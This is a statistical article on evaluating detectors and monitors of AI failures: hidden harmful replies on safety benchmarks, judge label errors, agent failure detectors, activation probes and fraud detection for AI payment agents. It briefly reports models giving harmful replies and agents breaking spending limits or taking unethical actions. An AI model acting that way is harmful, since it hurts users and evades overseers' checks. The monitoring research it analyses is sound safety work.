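| XGBoost, all features | 198 | 2.50 | 44 | 2.06 |

For Qwen, choosing the longest prompts finds fewer hidden failures than choosing at random, and choosing the shortest finds fewer still, so hidden failures must be more common among prompts of medium length. For Gemma, the longest prompts contain 35 hidden failures, only five fewer than the main model finds. Most of the lift for Qwen comes from the fact that, in this benchmark, prompts similar in meaning to known failures tend to fail too. A ranking by similarity finds 190 hidden failures, and XGBoost adds 11.

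To tell whether one ranking beats another, an analyst needs to know how far their findings overlap. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, a paper on drug screening, explain that two rankings of the same items usually make correlated errors. They consider McNemar's test, among other methods, which uses only the positives that one ranking finds and the other misses. Broadwater and Broadwater do not report the overlap, but for Gemma the totals alone rule out a clear advantage over ranking by prompt length. In the case most favourable to the main model, it found all 35 failures among the longest prompts, plus five more. If the rankings were equally good, a five-to-none split in one direction or the other would still occur 6% of the time.

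### What the lift saves

Following up one prompt takes 150 replies, so following up Qwen's 493 selected prompts takes 73,950. That is 368 replies for each hidden failure found, compared with about 935 under random selection. For Gemma the figures are about 2,100 and 3,900. The lift is the random-selection figure divided by the figure for the selected prompts. These figures leave out the 28,470 replies of the first run, which both methods need to identify the unresolved prompts.

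Another alternative, besides selecting whole prompts at random, is to use the same 73,950 replies for 15 more attempts at every one of Qwen's unresolved prompts. If a prompt fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance rises more slowly as n grows, so early attempts are the most productive.

As a rough model, suppose the failure probabilities of Qwen's prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.047 and 0.573, which matches the observed failure rate per reply and comes within 10% of the observed numbers of failing prompts. Under this model, 15 more attempts at every unresolved prompt would expose about 300 hidden failures, about 50% more than the 201 that the ranking found. The lift of 2.54 therefore applies to a tester who has already decided to make 150 attempts at each selected prompt. A tester free to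 choose the number of attempts might do better by spreading them across more prompts, perhaps with more attempts for those that score highest.

### One failure out of two

Broadwater and Broadwater also tested Qwen on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Here the follow-up was 20 more replies per prompt. They ran the test with and without a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and scored the replies both with the AIRBench judge's labels and with StrongREJECT's own scoring rules. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

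| System prompt and scoring | N | H | K | h | Lift | Chance that a random draw does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, AIRBench labels | 309 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 4.98 | 19% |
| Safety prompt, StrongREJECT rules | 305 | 8 | 31 | 2 | 2.46 | 19% |
| No safety prompt, AIRBench labels | 277 | 21 | 28 | 3 | 1.41 | 36% |
| No safety prompt, StrongREJECT rules | 279 | 16 | 28 | 2 | 1.25 | 49% |

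The lift of 4.98 comes from finding one of only two hidden failures. Drawing 31 of the 309 prompts at random leaves 278 undrawn, so the draw misses the first hidden failure with probability 278/309. If it misses the first, it misses the second with probability 277/308. Multiplying these gives an 80.9% chance of missing both, so a random draw finds at least one 19.1% of the time. It finds exactly one 18.1% of the time and both 1.0% of the time.

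With two hidden failures, the lift can only be 0, 4.98 or 9.97. Random draws have an average lift of 1, but no single draw can have a lift near 1. Finding one failure, for a lift of 4.98, could not have been good evidence for the ranking, because only finding both would have been hard to attribute to luck.

The general formula is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws in which no item can come up twice. The probability that a random selection contains exactly h positives is

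C(H, h) × C(N − H, K − h) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the selections with h positives and K − h negatives, and the denominator counts all possible selections. Adding up the probabilities for the observed h and every larger value gives the chance that a random draw does at least as well.

The number of positives found has a mean of Kπ under random selection and a standard deviation of

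√(Kπ(1 − π)(N − K)/(N − 1)).

For Gemma on AIRBench, a random draw finds 21.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The detector found 40, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a random draw does as well only about 6 times in 100,000. For Qwen, the 201 failures found are almost 16 standard deviations above the mean of 79. Gemma's lift of 1.87 is much stronger evidence that the detector works than the StrongREJECT lift of 4.98, because it comes from 40 findings instead of one.

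By the same test, searching Qwen's longest prompts first may be no worse than random sampling, since about 4% of random draws would also find 65 or fewer hidden failures. The 45 found among the shortest prompts are much harder to explain by chance.

The four StrongREJECT lifts are all above 1, but they are not independent results, because both scoring methods grade the same replies and all four tests use the same prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater treat StrongREJECT as supporting evidence and warn that the lift of 4.98 is hard to interpret.

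### What the intervals leave out

The hypergeometric test checks whether a ranking beats chance, while a confidence interval indicates by how much. Broadwater and Broadwater used the bootstrap to calculate the interval. They drew 2,000 new sets of prompts from the unresolved prompts, with repeats allowed, ranked each set by the original scores and recalculated the lift. The middle 95% of results runs from 2.30 to 2.81 for Qwen and from 1.34 to 2.36 for Gemma. The corresponding recall intervals are 23.1% to 28.2% for Qwen and 13.4% to 23.6% for Gemma.

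Ranking each new set again matters because the cutoff depends on the data. A simple binomial interval treats each hidden failure as an independent trial that the detector either passes or fails. But the selection always holds 10% of the prompts, so if a sample happens to contain many high-scoring positives, the cutoff rises and pushes others out. Ash and Hughes-Oliver give a formula for the variance of recall, due to Jiang and Zhao, that allows for this:

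R(1 − R)/H × [1 − 2λ + λ²b(1 − b)/(πR(1 − R))].

The part before the brackets is the binomial variance, and λ is the fraction of positives among items that score exactly at the cutoff. For Qwen, the binomial interval would run from 22.4% to 28.5%, slightly wider than the bootstrap interval. When positives are rare near the cutoff, λ is close to zero and the two intervals are almost the same, as they are for Gemma.

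The bootstrap is unreliable with very few positives. With two hidden failures, about 13% of the resampled sets would contain neither, leaving recall and lift undefined. Roughly another 23% would contain only the failure that the ranking found, giving a recall of 100%, and a similar share would contain only the one it missed, giving a recall of zero. Broadwater and Broadwater report that the intervals for all four StrongREJECT results were wide and consistent with no improvement over random selection. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, including for a score that combines precision and recall.

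Even the AIRBench intervals are probably too narrow. Broadwater and Broadwater kept the detector's scores fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation from retraining it on other replies. They also resampled prompts one by one, although the prompts fall into 314 groups of about 18 that share an intent. If prompts in a group tend to fail together, 18 of them carry less information than 18 unrelated prompts.

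The same dependence weakens the hypergeometric test, which compares the ranking with a random draw of individual prompts. A ranking unrelated to failure that placed prompts on the same subject together would select whole groups, so its results would vary more than those of such a draw. If failures within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of about 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7, and Gemma's result would fall from 4.3 standard deviations above chance to about 2.6. Qwen's result would remain significant even if the correlation were much larger. The paper does not report the actual correlation.

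### A base rate that grows with the number of attempts

The number of hidden failures found depends on how many replies are sampled per prompt. For Qwen, 13.5% of the AIRBench prompts failed at least once in the five-reply run and 27.3% in the 150-reply run. For Gemma, the figure rose from 1.5% to 5.1%. The failure rate per reply barely changed (7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen, 0.63% in both runs for Gemma), so the increase doesn't mean the models became less safe. A prompt that fails on average once in 100 replies has a 5% chance of being counted as a failure after five replies and a 78% chance after 150.

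Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) searched far longer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and generated one reply to each by choosing the most probable token at every step. 1.6% of the prompts got a harmful reply. With 10,000 random replies per prompt, 63.9% of the prompts got at least one harmful reply. Llama-3.1-8B also started at 1.6% but reached 74.0%, so a longer search can reveal a difference between two models that look equally safe in a short one.

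A longer search finds more positives, and once they outnumber the prompts the budget allows to be flagged, the maximum lift falls. At a base rate of 63.9%, no ranking could have a lift above 1.56, and a perfect ranking that selected 10% of the prompts would have a recall of 15.6%. The beta model shows a similar pattern for the unresolved AIRBench prompts. If Broadwater and Broadwater had stopped at 25 replies instead of 150, Qwen would have had about 390 hidden failures, so the recall ceiling would have been 100% instead of 62%, and the maximum lift 10 instead of 6.2. With 1,000 replies, there would have been about 1,080 hidden failures, a recall ceiling of 46% and a maximum lift of 4.6.

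The detector's lift also tends to fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one group of prompts fails 2% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time. After 25 attempts, 40% of the first group and 12% of the second have failed at least once, a ratio of 3.4. After 150 attempts, the figures are 95% and 53%, and the ratio is 1.8. With enough attempts, every prompt that can fail does fail, so ranking prompts by failure probability can only help separate them from prompts that never fail. Lifts from studies with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable, even with the same prompts and the same flag budget.

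One alternative is to count a query as positive if its probability of failure exceeds a chosen threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, and one of its measures is the fraction of queries above such a threshold. Taking more samples does not in itself raise a base rate defined this way, but it makes it easier to tell whether a query exceeds the threshold.

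### Errors in the judge's labels

Every count so far relies on an automatic judge. One of the two authors labelled 200 AIRBench replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80% of them. The judge's reported precision of 81.1% and recall of 76.0% imply that the author found 96 failures and the judge flagged 90 replies, 73 of which were among those 96. The judge therefore flagged 17 acceptable replies and missed 23 failures. Some failures counted as hidden may not have been, because one of the first five replies had also failed and the judge missed it.

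There is a standard correction for a rate measured by an imperfect judge, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the judge's recall, and specificity is the fraction of acceptable replies that it passes, which is 87 of 104, or 84%. For Qwen's flag rate of 7.5%, the formula gives a failure rate of −15%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the error rates from the 200 replies do not carry over to the full data. The judge flagged 45% of the replies in that sample, compared with 7.5% of Qwen's replies overall and 0.6% of Gemma's, so the sample cannot be typical.

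Small error rates matter here because a prompt counts as a failure if even one of its 150 replies is flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 860, 16% of safe prompts would get at least one false flag, which matches Qwen's entire hidden-failure rate. A check of 200 replies cannot detect an error rate that low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against human labels, found that this way of counting inflates the measured success of attacks on models, and that several flagged replies per request are more reliable evidence than one. At a false-flag rate of one in 1,000, requiring two flags instead of one lowers the fraction of safe prompts counted as failures from 14% to 1%. The stricter rule also misses some prompts that really do fail about once in 150 attempts.

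Label errors affect the lift differently depending on where they fall in the ranking. The table below shows how some invented error patterns would affect Qwen's results.

| Assumption | Found / total | Recall | Lift | Recall ceiling | Maximum lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 201 / 790 | 25.4% | 2.54 | 62.4% | 6.2 |
| 150 false positives, spread evenly | 186 / 640 | 29.1% | 2.90 | 77.0% | 7.7 |
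| 150 false positives, 60 of them in the top tenth | 141 / 640 | 22.0% | 2.20 | 77.0% | 7.7 |
| 150 missed failures, spread evenly | 216 / 940 | 23.0% | 2.29 | 52.4% | 5.2 |

False positives make the measured lift too low if they are spread evenly through the ranking, and too high if they are concentrated at the top. The second case could easily happen in Broadwater and Broadwater's design, because the same judge labelled both the training data and the follow-up replies. If the judge tends to mislabel replies on some subject as failures, the detector can learn to rank that subject highly, and the follow-up run will appear to confirm the ranking.

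High overall agreement with humans would not rule this out. Using simulations, Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on uncorrected judge labels can produce false findings even when the judge and humans agree closely. Arawjo's remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items, then use those labels to estimate and remove the judge's bias. To correct a lift, people would need to check prompts both inside and outside the selected tenth, because the lift depends on the difference between the two. On AIRBench, the 150-reply run covered every prompt, so H is known up to label error, but in live traffic H would have to be estimated as well.

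## Agent failures: the same detector at 87%, 5% and 1% positives

In the search for hidden failures, the base rate grew because testers sampled more replies, but it can change far more when a detector moves from test data to real use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on 165 runs, of which 144 (87%) were failures. Its flags were right 98% of the time. If 1% of runs failed and the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its flags would be right 6% of the time.

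### A detector built from successful runs

The runs come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model works as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. A second model plays the customer, and the agent uses software tools to look up and change records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The agent here, Llama-3.1-8B, usually failed without crashing. In most failed runs it stopped too early, often by transferring the customer to a human.

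Labelled failures are scarce in real use, so Naagarajan and Streif measure how far a run departs from a set of known successes, which they call trusted runs. They combine three signals:

- **Activations.** Just before each step, the detector reads the 4,096 numbers in the agent's last layer. It measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean in the trusted runs, then takes the root mean square. The most unusual step gives the run its score.
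- **Text.** A separate model turns the agent's messages into an embedding, and the detector measures its distance from the average embedding of the trusted runs.
- **Tool errors.** The detector checks whether any tool call returned an error.

Naagarajan and Streif put the signals on a common scale, again using only trusted runs, and add them with equal weights.

The threshold also comes from the trusted runs. For a false positive rate of 10%, it is the score that 10% of them exceed. This fixes the false positive rate F, so the flag budget b depends on the traffic. The rate applies to whole runs, and a 10% rate per step would flag many more runs.

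At this threshold the detector had a recall of 63.2% and a precision of 97.8%. These figures imply that it flagged 91 of the 144 failures and 2 of the 21 successes.

### From false positive rate to flag budget

Of N runs, H are failures and N − H are successes. The detector flags RH of the failures and F(N − H) of the successes. Adding these and dividing by N gives the flag budget:

b = πR + (1 − π)F.

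At a base rate of 5%, the flagged share b is 0.05 × 0.632 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 12.7%. Precision is πR/b = 0.0316/0.1266, or 25%, and lift is R/b = 0.632/0.1266, or 5.0. In the table below, the first column uses the counts from the test data, and the other two assume that recall stays at 63.2% and the false positive rate at 10%. Naagarajan and Streif report the precisions, and the other rows follow from the formulas.

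| | 87% failures | 5% failures | 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag budget | 56% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Recall | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Precision | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| Lift | 1.12 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum lift | 1.15 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Recall ceiling | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of ceiling | 98% | 63% | 63% |
| Share, corrected for chance | 83% | 58% | 59% |

The precision of 98% is only a modest improvement on random sampling, where 87% of the chosen runs would be failures. No detector could have a lift above 1.15 on these data.

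Between the last two columns, precision falls while lift rises. Among 1,000 runs with 50 failures, the detector flags about 32 failures and 95 successes. Among 1,000 runs with 10 failures, it flags about 6 failures and 99 successes. False alarms barely change while failures found drop by a factor of five, so precision drops by a factor of about four. Lift is the detector's precision divided by that of a random sample, which drops by a factor of five, so lift rises.

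Dividing the top and bottom of R/b by F shows how lift depends on the base rate:

L = Λ/(1 + π(Λ − 1)), where Λ = R/F.

Λ is known in statistics as the likelihood ratio. Here it is 6.32, meaning the detector flags positives at 6.32 times the rate it flags negatives. Lift approaches Λ as positives become rarer and 1 as they become more common. Any detector that does better than chance therefore has higher lift on data with a smaller share of positives, even if the detector hasn't improved. Recall minus the false positive rate, which Powers calls informedness, doesn't depend on the share of positives and is about 53% in all three columns.

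### What it takes for half of the flags to be right

The likelihood ratio also determines precision, most simply in the form of odds:

P/(1 − P) = Λ × π/(1 − π).

From this relation Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the smallest likelihood ratio that gives a precision of at least α:

Λ ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π.

For a precision of one half, the first factor is 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 19 at a base rate of 5%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. Pollanen writes about the tools US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent offence before trial. Such arrests have a base rate of 2% to 5% in most places, and the tools' published likelihood ratios are about 2 to 6.

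Recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies does not help. As long as the new scale keeps everyone in the same order, each threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that flags the same people.

A stricter threshold can improve precision, but it lowers recall. When Naagarajan and Streif tighten the false positive rate from 20% to 10% and then 5%, recall falls from 70.8% to 63.2% and then 57.6%, while the likelihood ratio rises from 3.5 to 6.3 and then 11.5. Even the strictest threshold gives a precision of only 38% at a base rate of 5%, and 10% at 1%.

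For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, with recall still at 57.6%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.6%. A test with 21 successes cannot measure a rate that low, because one false alarm is already a rate of 4.8%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 500 successes to rule out a rate of 0.6% with 95% confidence.

A precision of 50% is a demanding standard for a flag that only leads someone to read a log. Pollanen uses it because a wrong flag can contribute to someone's detention, whereas Naagarajan and Streif recommend their detector only for ranking runs for human review. At a precision of 6%, reviewers read about 17 runs for each failure they find, compared with 100 if they choose runs at random.

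### Which rankings survive a change of base rate

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that check whether a paper's references are genuine. In its main test set, 54% of the references were fake or wrong. It also gives precision at a 2% base rate, which it describes as realistic for conference submissions. The recalls and false positive rates below come from the paper, and the remaining columns are calculated from the formulas.

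| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% | Flag budget at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 11% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% | 71% |

The models rank in the same order in both precision columns. At any given base rate, a higher likelihood ratio means a higher precision, so changing the base rate alone cannot reorder them. When Kim and colleagues varied the base rate from 1% to 5%, the order stayed essentially the same.

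Despite that order, the better model for a conference depends on how many references its reviewers can check. Suppose it receives 10,000 references, 200 of them bad. Gemini flags 585 references and finds 95 of the bad ones, while Opus flags 1,690 and finds 181. If reviewers can check only 585 references, Gemini is the better choice, because a random 585 of Opus's flags would include only about 63 bad references. If they can check 1,690, Opus is better, because checking all of Gemini's flags and filling the remaining time with other references at random would find only about 107.

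Rankings by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can reverse when the base rate changes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical, and tests whether monitors can predict the outcome from the earlier steps. Flagging every sequence gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. Gemma3-4B's average F1 was also 0.667, well above GPT-OSS-120B's 0.455.

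At a base rate of 8%, GPT-OSS-120B's flags are right 90% of the time and its recall is 38%. This gives an F1 of about 0.53, while flagging everything gives only 0.15. Higher base rates raise the F1 of flagging everything, and the agent data are an extreme case. Because 87% of the 165 runs are positives, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for Naagarajan and Streif's detector.

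A detector with a good F1 on balanced data can also have low precision when positives are rare. Gemma3-27B had an F1 of 0.839 on *PreAct-Bench*, but at a base rate of 8% only 35% of its flags would be right. The 8% is roughly the share of users' queries that are malicious, used in place of a measured rate of misbehaviour by models.

For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives a precision of 100%, so it raised no false alarms. But the benchmark has about 500 ethical sequences, so the model's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, precision would be about 91% if 8% of sequences were unethical, but only about 10% if 0.1% were.

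### Recall at 1% false positives on a balanced test set

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations in their test sets, and the best prompted language model caught 55%.

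McKenzie and colleagues balanced all six test sets, so half of the conversations are high-stakes. The probe flagged 22% of all conversations (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.01). A perfect detector with that many flags would catch 44% of the high-stakes ones. The probe caught 43%, which is 98% of that ceiling.

But that 98% is misleading, because the recall ceiling b/π makes sense for a budget chosen in advance. In Gulati and Wunder's study of wrong answers, a limit on reviewers' time set the budget at 5%. Here, 22% is just the share of conversations the probe flagged, and it is that low only because the probe missed more than half of the positives. This study fixed the false positive rate instead. A perfect detector at the same rate would catch every high-stakes conversation, so the ceiling is 100%, and the probe's 43% recall is far below it.

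McKenzie and colleagues say they chose a 1% false positive rate based on what users would accept, "such as 1% of samples being flagged". The false positive rate is close to the share of samples flagged only when positives are rare. With this probe, a 1% false positive rate means flagging 22% of conversations at a base rate of 50%, 3.1% at 5%, 1.4% at 1% and 1.04% at 0.1%. The probe's likelihood ratio is 43, so half of its flags would be right at a base rate of 2.3%, and 30% would be right at a base rate of 1%.

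In their summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes work better as a first filter than alone. A false positive then leads only to some extra computation by a second monitor, so they consider false positive rates of 20% to 40% reasonable. When positives are rare, that means sending 20% to 40% of all traffic to the second monitor.

Their experiment with such a cascade does use a fixed budget, but for a different group of conversations. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then reads the k% whose scores are closest to the median. The final score for those is the average of the two monitors' scores. On a balanced test set, the median lies near the boundary between high and low stakes, where the probe is least certain.

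If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the median score would fall well within the range of ordinary conversations. Under the normal-distribution model from the section on wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.92, the middle 10% of scores would contain only about 1.5% of the positives, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. Most positives would still have high probe scores, but the cascade would never send them to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this selection rule for deployment. The savings they measured therefore do not show how much a cascade would save on traffic with few positives.

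Later work on probes still uses this way of testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with very few positives and up to 1,750 negatives, but tested them on balanced data and reported recall at a false positive rate of 1%. With one to ten positives, training on all the negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the best probes' recall by 9.3 percentage points for spam emails and 3.4 for dishonest answers. When they tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points but raised AUROC by 0.012, so a reader who saw only AUROC would have missed the loss.

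### Fixed rate or fixed budget

The main argument for reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate is that both numbers can carry over to another base rate. Recall depends only on the positives and the false positive rate only on the negatives, so researchers can test on whatever mixture is convenient. To match a realistic base rate of 1%, a test set with 144 failures would need 14,400 runs. One version reports recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which shows how quickly a detector weakens as the threshold tightens.

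The argument for fixing the flag budget rather than the false positive rate is that the budget determines how many runs reviewers must read. At a 10% false positive rate, Naagarajan and Streif's reviewers would get about 105 flags from 1,000 runs if 1% of the runs had failed and about 564 if 87% had. Naagarajan and Streif advise choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. A team can also count its flags directly, whereas measuring the false positive rate in live traffic requires knowing which unflagged runs were successes.

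But recall at a fixed budget depends on the base rate. A budget of 10% would give a recall of about 63% at a base rate of 1% and 60% at 5%, based on interpolation between Naagarajan and Streif's thresholds. At a base rate of 87%, no detector could exceed 11.5% recall with that budget. Recall at a 10% budget on the original test data would therefore be almost useless for predicting performance where failures are rare.

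The formula for b allows readers to convert between the two conventions. Someone who knows a detector's recall at several false positive rates can estimate their own base rate and look for the threshold at which πR + (1 − π)F equals their budget. In the other direction,

F = (b − πR)/(1 − π).

A paper that gives recall at a fixed budget therefore also needs to state its base rate. Recall at several false positive rates is more useful to publish, provided the rates go low enough. A single detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms on the tens of millions of coding trajectories that OpenAI's monitor covered, far more than the roughly 1,000 conversations that went to staff.

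Small test sets limit how low a false positive rate we can measure. One of McKenzie and colleagues' six test sets has 86 conversations, about 43 of them low-stakes. A single false positive among those 43 is a rate of about 2.3%, so the set is too small to distinguish a 1% rate from zero.

The threshold also depends on which data a team uses to set it. The 90th percentile of scores among successful runs gives a false positive rate of 10%. The 90th percentile among all runs gives a flag budget of 10%, and if 5% of runs fail, the false positive rate of Naagarajan and Streif's detector would be about 7.4%. A team that treats unlabelled traffic as if every run succeeded therefore gets a stricter threshold than it intended.

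### Whether the rates survive new traffic

The calculations for 5% and 1% assume label shift, meaning that only the proportion of failures changes and that failures and successes each look the same as before. This is a strong assumption for agents, because an agent that fails 1% of the time is almost certainly a different model from one that fails 87% of the time, and its remaining failures may be of a different kind.

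This detector's performance depends heavily on the kind of failure. In the same 165 runs, the activation signal had an AUROC of 0.90 for failures where the agent made a wrong change to the database and 0.76 for those where it gave up. In a larger set that included these runs, the AUROC was only 0.62 for failures without any tool error. If a better agent fails mostly without tool errors, recall could be well below 63%.

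Some evidence suggests that a low failure rate does not itself make detection harder. Naagarajan and Streif tested the activation signal on four models that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator. The AUROC was 0.65 for the model that succeeded 29% of the time, 0.63 for one that succeeded 78% of the time, and 0.81 for one that succeeded 85% of the time.

The false positive rate is uncertain even if the traffic doesn't change, because the threshold was set using only 21 successful runs, two of which score above it. If those runs are a random sample of successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. At a base rate of 5%, the detector would then flag anywhere from 6% of runs, with 53% precision, to 32% of runs, with 10% precision.

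Some signals depend on details of the test unrelated to the agent. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation signal's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A smaller change, adding randomness to the agent's choice of words, lowered the activation signal's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793. Recalibrating on new successes brought it back to 0.814. Naagarajan and Streif recommend calibrating separately for each deployment and checking regularly afterwards.

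Kim and colleagues measured larger shifts in the false positive rate itself. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main test set and 75.9% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which are too recent for its training data. Opus 4.7's rate on the same test set rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September because the hosted model's behaviour had changed. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

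If Opus's recall had been 90.6% in both months, its precision at a base rate of 2% would have fallen from 20% to 11%. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags would have almost doubled, which reviewers would notice. With a fixed budget, their workload would have stayed the same, but false alarms would have pushed true positives off the list. This would have lowered recall, which reviewers cannot see unless they also check some unflagged items.

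A detector can flag more runs either because failures have become more common or because its false positive rate has risen. In the agent example, flags would rise from 10.5% to 12.7% of runs if the failure rate went from 1% to 5%, or if failures stayed at 1% and the false positive rate went from 10% to about 12.1%. Reviewers can tell these apart by checking what share of flags are correct, which would be 25% if failures had become more common and 5% if only false positives had.

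## Payment fraud and customer risk: how recall changes with the review budget

A detector finds more positives when reviewers accept more flags, so each recall figure is one point on a curve. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) reports four points on such a curve for software that looks for fraud in payments made by AI agents. Recall rose from 26% at a 1% review budget to 69% at a 20% budget, but doubling the budget from 5% to 10% did not raise recall.

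### One pipeline at four budgets

The agents choose services, accept quoted prices and pay without asking a person to confirm. Srivastava and Paul use statistics on a real payment system to generate synthetic sessions, each a sequence of one agent's actions, and add twenty classes of fraud. These include an outsider diverting the money, the agent breaking its spending limit and a genuine seller taking too much.

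Both authors work for Gordon AI, which builds the detectors they test. The company also runs a payment system for agents, according to *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, the documentation for one of its detectors. On an earlier version of the benchmark with 15 attack scenarios, its full pipeline had an F1 of 0.93 and no false positives. The newer results are much less favorable, but the same people wrote both the attacks and the detectors.

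Seven detectors check prices, payees, spending patterns and duplicate charges, and the pipeline combines their results into one score. Srivastava and Paul set the threshold using only clean training sessions, so their "10% review budget" allows flags on up to 10% of clean sessions. It limits the false positive rate, not the share of all sessions flagged. The test results cover 1,821 clean sessions, 533 in which money was lost by accident (some of which also contain fraud) and 646 other sessions with fraud. At the 10% budget, the published rates imply about 118, 528 and 248 flags in these groups, or 30% of all sessions.

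The table shows the four published recalls. The other columns are calculated from them, and the two precision columns assume that 1% of sessions are fraudulent.

| Budget | Recall | Recall divided by budget | Recall gained per unit of added budget | Precision of all flags | Precision of the added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 26 | 26 | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 44% | 8.8 | 4.5 | 8.2% | 4.3% |
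| 10% | 44% | 4.4 | 0 | 4.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 69% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.4% | 2.5% |

Because the budget is a false positive rate, the third column is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, not lift. The two can differ greatly even when fraud is rare, if the false positive rate is much lower than the base rate. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) caught 1,141 of 4,064 fraudulent payments and wrongly flagged 190 of 114,044 legitimate ones. Its likelihood ratio, recall divided by the false positive rate, is about 168, but it flagged 1.13% of all payments, so its lift is only 25.

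An automated code reviewer in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had a recall of 30.0% at a false positive rate of 16.0%, a ratio of recall to false positive rate of 1.9. The payment pipeline had a lower recall of 26% at the 1% budget, but its ratio of recall to budget was 26.

### What the next unit of review adds

Recall divided by budget is an average over everything flagged so far. The pipeline flags the most suspicious sessions first, so the early flags usually contain the most fraud. Each later increase in the budget adds less recall per flag and pulls the average down.

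Someone deciding whether to expand review needs to know the gain from the added flags alone. When the budget is a share of all items, this gain is the marginal lift, which is the rise in recall divided by the rise in flag budget. It equals the precision of the added flags divided by the base rate, by the same cancellation that gives L = P/π.

Suppose the company considers raising its review budget from 10% to 20%. In 10,000 sessions with 100 frauds, reviewers would read 1,015 more sessions and find 25 more frauds, or one in 41. The increase is worthwhile only if catching a fraud saves at least the cost of 41 reviews. A manager who used the average over all flags at the 20% budget, one fraud in 30, might approve an expansion that loses money.

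*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the general rule. The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(1 − π) × cost of a false positive / (π × cost of a miss).

In the table, the slope between two budgets is the recall gained per unit of added budget. At a base rate of 1%, a slope of 2.5 justifies the larger budget if a miss costs at least 40 times as much as a false positive.

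The slope drops to zero and then rises to 2.5, when it should fall steadily. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the slope never rises as the threshold loosens if and only if the probability of a positive never falls as the score rises. They also note that curves from real samples usually break this pattern. The remedy is to choose at random between two thresholds. If the pipeline flagged everything above the threshold with a 5% false positive rate, plus a random third of what the threshold with a 20% rate would add, its false positive rate would be 10% and its recall would be about 52% instead of 44%.

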